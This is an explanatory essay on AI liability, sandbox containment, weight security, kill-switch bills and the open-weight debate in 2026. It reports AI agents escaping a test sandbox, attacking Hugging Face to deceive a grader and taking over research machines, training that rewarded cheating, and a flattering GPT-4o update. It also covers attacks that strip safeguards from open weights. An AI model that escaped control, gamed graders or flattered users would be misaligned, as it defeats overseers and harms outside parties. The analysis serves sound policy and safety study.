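He is right that an agent's independence should not excuse the company that runs it. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by saying that the system caused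 the harm autonomously. The law applies to individuals as well as companies, so the owner of an OpenClaw agent couldn't use that defence either.

AB 316 still lets defendants present evidence about causes and about what they could have foreseen. This is sensible because an agent's behaviour can be part of the explanation. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, said OpenAI's models had been told to hack but "not told to leave the building". Nobody had planned for hundreds of agents to organise themselves and attack another company to deceive a grader. An account that mentions only the weak sandbox leaves out why the agents tried to get through it.

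Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable is compatible with his statement that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". For negligence, a defendant generally has to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. OpenAI knew that it was giving hacking tasks to models without their usual filters, and some of those models had already got online. An attack on an outside computer was therefore a foreseeable kind of harm, even if the choice of Hugging Face was not.

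The stronger reason to include a model's unforeseen behaviour when explaining an escape is that a company that sees only a security failure will repair the sandbox, and the next agent may find another way out. OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for cheating, and Anthropic concluded that leaving certain exercises out of training had probably made Mythos 5 worse. People made those training decisions, so investigating the models' behaviour leads back to the companies. The word "rogue" is misleading when it implies that the behaviour had no cause.

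Blaming a company's culture can also be too simple. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If so, a more cautious culture at OpenAI would have helped, but would not have given the company a reliable way to control the agents.

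Whether executives should be personally liable is a separate dispute. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. The office also alleges a public nuisance and wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. California has named no individual, but its complaint includes 100 unnamed defendants, a standard device that lets the state add people later if it finds evidence against them.

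That evidence could come from OpenAI's own files. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand documents about who decided to run the tests without monitoring and who let them restart in July. It can also ask how OpenAI trained the research model, which the company kept out of the outside investigators' published report.

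## Controls before release and containment after it

Courts and regulators usually deal with a release after it has caused harm, but developers can do far more beforehand, while they still hold every copy of the weights.

### Choosing and tracing recipients

Vetting means checking who applicants are and why they want access. It can keep out people who give false names, but it can't identify who will later share the file. Meta turned some LLaMA applicants away and still lost control of the weights within about a week. Vetting works better for a hosted service, because the company can remove someone it shouldn't have approved. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to test its capabilities, and opened it to the public on 9 July 2026.

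A developer that hands out weights can also watermark each recipient's copy differently, for instance by slightly changing some of the weights. This may deter an employee who could lose their job over a leak, but retraining the model can weaken the watermark, and a recipient whose copy leaks can claim a hacker stole it.

Contractors need narrower limits than most companies seem to have set. The contractors who used Claude Mythos without permission had obtained a key that gave access to several models outside their assigned work. A key that works for only one model and expires at the end of the job would have been much less useful to them. Such a key wouldn't stop a contractor from misusing their assigned model, so the company still has to log what contractors do and review the logs.

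### Protecting weights from theft

In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. skilled professionals making opportunistic attempts
3. criminal gangs and insiders
4. routine operations by leading state hacking agencies
5. those agencies' highest-priority operations

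RAND thought the top level would take years of further work and help from national security agencies.

Companies have been fairly vague about where they are on this scale. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends level 2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks and level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but these recommendations don't show which level the company has reached. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protection for Claude Opus 4, mainly against criminals and other attackers without government backing. About a week earlier, it had changed its standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The exclusion is significant because the LLaMA and Mistral leaks both seem to have come from people with permission to hold the files.

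One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which works because the weights are so large. At 10 megabits a second, a 2,000-gigabyte model would take about 18 days to copy, giving staff time to notice. The 60-megabyte file that exposed Claude Code's source would take 48 seconds, so the same limit is almost useless for protecting code, documents or keys.

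The public evidence from 2026 comes mostly from incidents. Researchers at Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours but, by Anthropic's account, did not reach any weights. That is mildly encouraging about level 2 but is weak evidence about level 3, because a criminal gang could keep trying for months. OpenAI moved its research model's weights to restricted storage only after agents had taken over some of its research machines.

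### Checking that a test is sealed

Before a test, someone should try every route from the test machine to the internet, rather than trusting the settings or the testing company's description. This check would have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but not the unknown flaw that let OpenAI's agents out.

Developers therefore also need a monitor that can end a test without waiting for a person, and need to test the automatic stop as well as the alarm. On 20 September, OpenAI's alarm worked within minutes, but the automatic stop failed. Two days earlier, according to Stan, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed an executive order directing California officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models. More usefully, the order also directed them to check regularly that the switch works.

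### Making open weights harder to misuse

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can't rely on filters or monitoring, because users can turn both off. It can try to build safeguards into the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) warns that enough retraining can undo any such safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards slow and expensive.

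Training a finished model to forget dangerous material has worked badly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods resist several hundred steps of hostile retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights. Some of these defences protect against only one kind of attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that they leave the harmful knowledge in place, and recommends testing them against abliteration as well as fine-tuning.

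#### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can instead remove the material before the model learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. A program searched the training documents for terms connected with biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped every document it flagged, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, for part of the training, a second program read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the models did about as well on unrelated subjects as models trained without it.

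The researchers then retrained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models still had much less knowledge of the subject than an unfiltered one. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant to retraining as earlier methods. But the retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which someone could rent for perhaps $100, and a determined attacker could spend far more.

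Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous facts that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it. Further training reduced this problem, but none of the defences worked against retraining combined with supplied text.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the main result using the same models. It showed that a filtered model's weights can be rewritten, with little compute, so that the model gives the same answers but learns faster. After brief retraining, the rewritten model got 69.3% of the training questions right, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without the rewriting.

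They concluded that filtering may add little or no resistance, which is somewhat stronger than their results support. On questions the models had not trained on, the rewritten model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, so part of the gap may remain, although three runs of each are too few to be sure. The attack also took only 293 steps. Still, an attacker will choose the fastest method, so nobody should now quote the 10,000 steps as a guarantee.

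#### Newer methods

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) tested an addition to data filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most strongly medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that pushed the model away from predicting some of the removed text. A model with about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.1 million for filtering alone.

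That is 20 times the resistance, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of what the model had trained on. The figure can't be compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to confine dangerous knowledge to removable parts of the model. During training, text about a subject such as virology mainly updates a small module reserved for that subject. The developer can leave the module in for approved laboratories and delete it before publishing the weights. One training run produced five versions of the model, at a fifth of the cost of training five models on filtered data.

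In models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting the modules worked about as well as filtering the training text, and it worked better when half the text had no subject labels. In that case, the model with deleted modules was still about as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model was about as good as an ordinary one 85% of the way through. The retraining attacks used only about half a million tokens. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

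The *Deep Ignorance* models are far smaller than models that companies release, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. It remains unclear whether filtering can remove hacking skill, which was involved in most of the serious incidents of 2026, without also removing the skill to defend a computer.

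### What developers and hosts can stop afterwards

The controls that remain after a release depend on who runs the computer. Each has a limited reach:

| Measure | Who can take it | What it stops | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling an account or key | The company running the model | Further use through that account | Answers already sent, and other accounts |
| Takedown or removal by a host | The website, often after a legal notice | Downloads from that site | Private copies and other sites |
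| Shutting down a rented server | The company that owns the machine | The model or agent running there | Copies on other machines |
| Switching off a hosted model | The company running the model | All use on its servers, harmless use included | Any weights already outside |
| Publishing a corrected version | The maker of an open-weight model | The fault, for people who switch | Everyone who keeps the old version |

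In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI couldn't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

They recommend staged release, in which a developer offers a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights. Problems that users find in the meantime can still change the decision to publish. Meta in effect did this with Muse Spark 1.2, which was available as a closed model for about ten weeks before the company published the weights of a version of it.

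Switching off a hosted model works, but it can also cut off people who were not the target. After the US order in June to cut off foreign nationals, Anthropic found it impractical to check nationality across a shared cloud service. It switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, according to The Next Web, although some firms reportedly kept access to Mythos. Anthropic later restored the models. An advantage of this kind of control is that the company can reverse the shutdown if the order was a mistake.

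### The kill-switch bills in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large companies to maintain the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. It would apply to systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

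After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use these powers. The company would have to preserve the weights and its records. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

Stan reports that the attack on Hugging Face led Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to introduce the bill. Its text is timestamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so Lieu and Moran must have started work on it for other reasons.

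The bill is a poor fit for that attack. Its list of serious incidents excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a structured test. The government could argue that the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. But the research model behind most of the attack wasn't available to outsiders, so the bill might not cover it.

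The bill would also do little about open weights. A company that only publishes weights would probably fall outside it, and one that also runs a service could shut down only its own servers. If somebody stole a model, the government would have nobody to send the order to.

Two other bills divide the power differently. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave shutdown decisions to the companies. The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. This bill is better suited to escapes from tests because it covers internal use, though the attack on Hugging Face may not have met such a high threshold.

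Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that large models run across many data centres built to keep working when one part fails, and that the company may not control all of them. This makes a shutdown slower and harder to rehearse, but Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June suggests a shutdown is possible.

### How much time secrecy buys

Keeping a model's weights secret mostly delays the day when anyone can download an equally capable model, because open-weight models keep improving. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to the Center for AI Safety. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

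Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one with similar hacking ability would arrive between early August and early November. A leak of the Mythos weights on the day of the announcement would therefore have given outsiders that ability four to seven months early. A leak three months later would have given it to them one to four months early, and a leak after seven months would, on this reasoning, have made no difference.

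Those months can be valuable for fixing flaws, which is why Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. Security researchers told NPR that companies defending themselves with the best closed models may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones.

But the example is too simple, because a leak would do more than make one model available earlier. Rival developers could study the leaked model and train their own on its answers, so their next models would arrive sooner as well. A leak of an unreleased model would also make the ability available earlier still, because companies use their models internally before announcing them.

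The gap is an average for one kind of ability, and it may change. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, or American companies prevented them from copying closed models, secrecy would delay others for longer. A very large model needs expensive hardware, so a leak would at first help a government or a well-funded criminal group far more than a hobbyist.

The biggest problem is that a delay gives people more protection in some fields than in others. Programmers can fix many software flaws within four months. Developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so a four-month delay would do much less to protect people against a new virus.

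### Marginal risk

The lead-time example shows one way to estimate marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond that posed by what is already available from other models, search engines and books. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues recommended assessing it by starting with a specific threat, then asking how dangerous that threat already is without the open model, how good existing defences are, and how much harder the model would make the threat to defend against.

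OpenAI made this kind of argument for gpt-oss when it reported that other open-weight models already scored about as well on most of its tests. Anthropic made it for a closed model in June, when it objected to the government's order partly because, it said, other models such as GPT-5.5 already had the ability that worried officials.

It makes sense to compare a new release with the models already available, because withholding something that everyone already has protects nobody. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If ten developers in turn each increase the danger by 10%, each can call its own contribution small, yet the danger ends up about 2.6 times as high as it started. Regulators therefore need a fixed limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

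### The argument over restricting open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The US government accused Moonshot of distilling it from Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training it on Fable 5's answers. TechRadar reported that Moonshot denied this. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

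Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published a letter on 24 July urging Washington not to restrict open weights (NVIDIA, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed later, and the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The signatories argued that open models let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own or depending on one supplier. They conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

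A recent example is Hugging Face's investigation of July's attack. The leading hosted models blocked the company's requests because they contained real attack commands, but with GLM-5.2 it went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Hugging Face added in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that none of the stolen passwords in the records had to leave its systems.

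This is good evidence that defenders benefit from open weights, but weaker evidence against restricting the most dangerous ones. A closed developer could have avoided the refusals by giving trusted investigators a version that refused less, but the records would still have gone to another company. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

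The signatories' comparison of open weights with open-source software is less convincing. Volunteers who find a flaw in a program can usually see the faulty line and fix it, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. An attacker also has no reason to install the safer version. CrowdStrike signed the letter, but by November its chief executive was warning about the lack of guardrails.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable open and closed models, tighter controls on chips, and action against large-scale distillation.

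Amodei doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as his main example. His argument is persuasive for pandemics, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that wide access does help defenders more in some security work. The balance probably differs by field, which is a reason to test for particular dangers rather than make one rule for all open models.

Enforcement is another reason to doubt a general ban. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the US could deter most ordinary users from using a model that had failed its tests by stopping American hosts and cloud companies from offering it. The US couldn't easily enforce its laws on servers abroad, so the article recommends cooperation with China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues on economic grounds that rules penalising open models at home would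 hand leadership in them to other countries.

The White House's voluntary testing scheme initially left out open-weight models. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticised this decision because open-weight models arguably pose the greatest risks. In August, WIRED reported that officials planned to include open-weight models once they matched the best closed ones.

In their letter, the companies asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That policy is workable for a hosted model, because the developer can respond once the harm appears. With open weights, nobody can withdraw the model by the time harm is demonstrated, so testing has to happen before release and include altered versions of the model. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that developers often test only the original model, which produces overly favourable results.

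Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. The framework recommends stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because developers can't add safeguards to open models after release. But *Beyond the Binary* found that developers and governments still have no common standard for deciding which models are too dangerous to publish. Without one, each company decides for itself whether its model is safe enough to publish.
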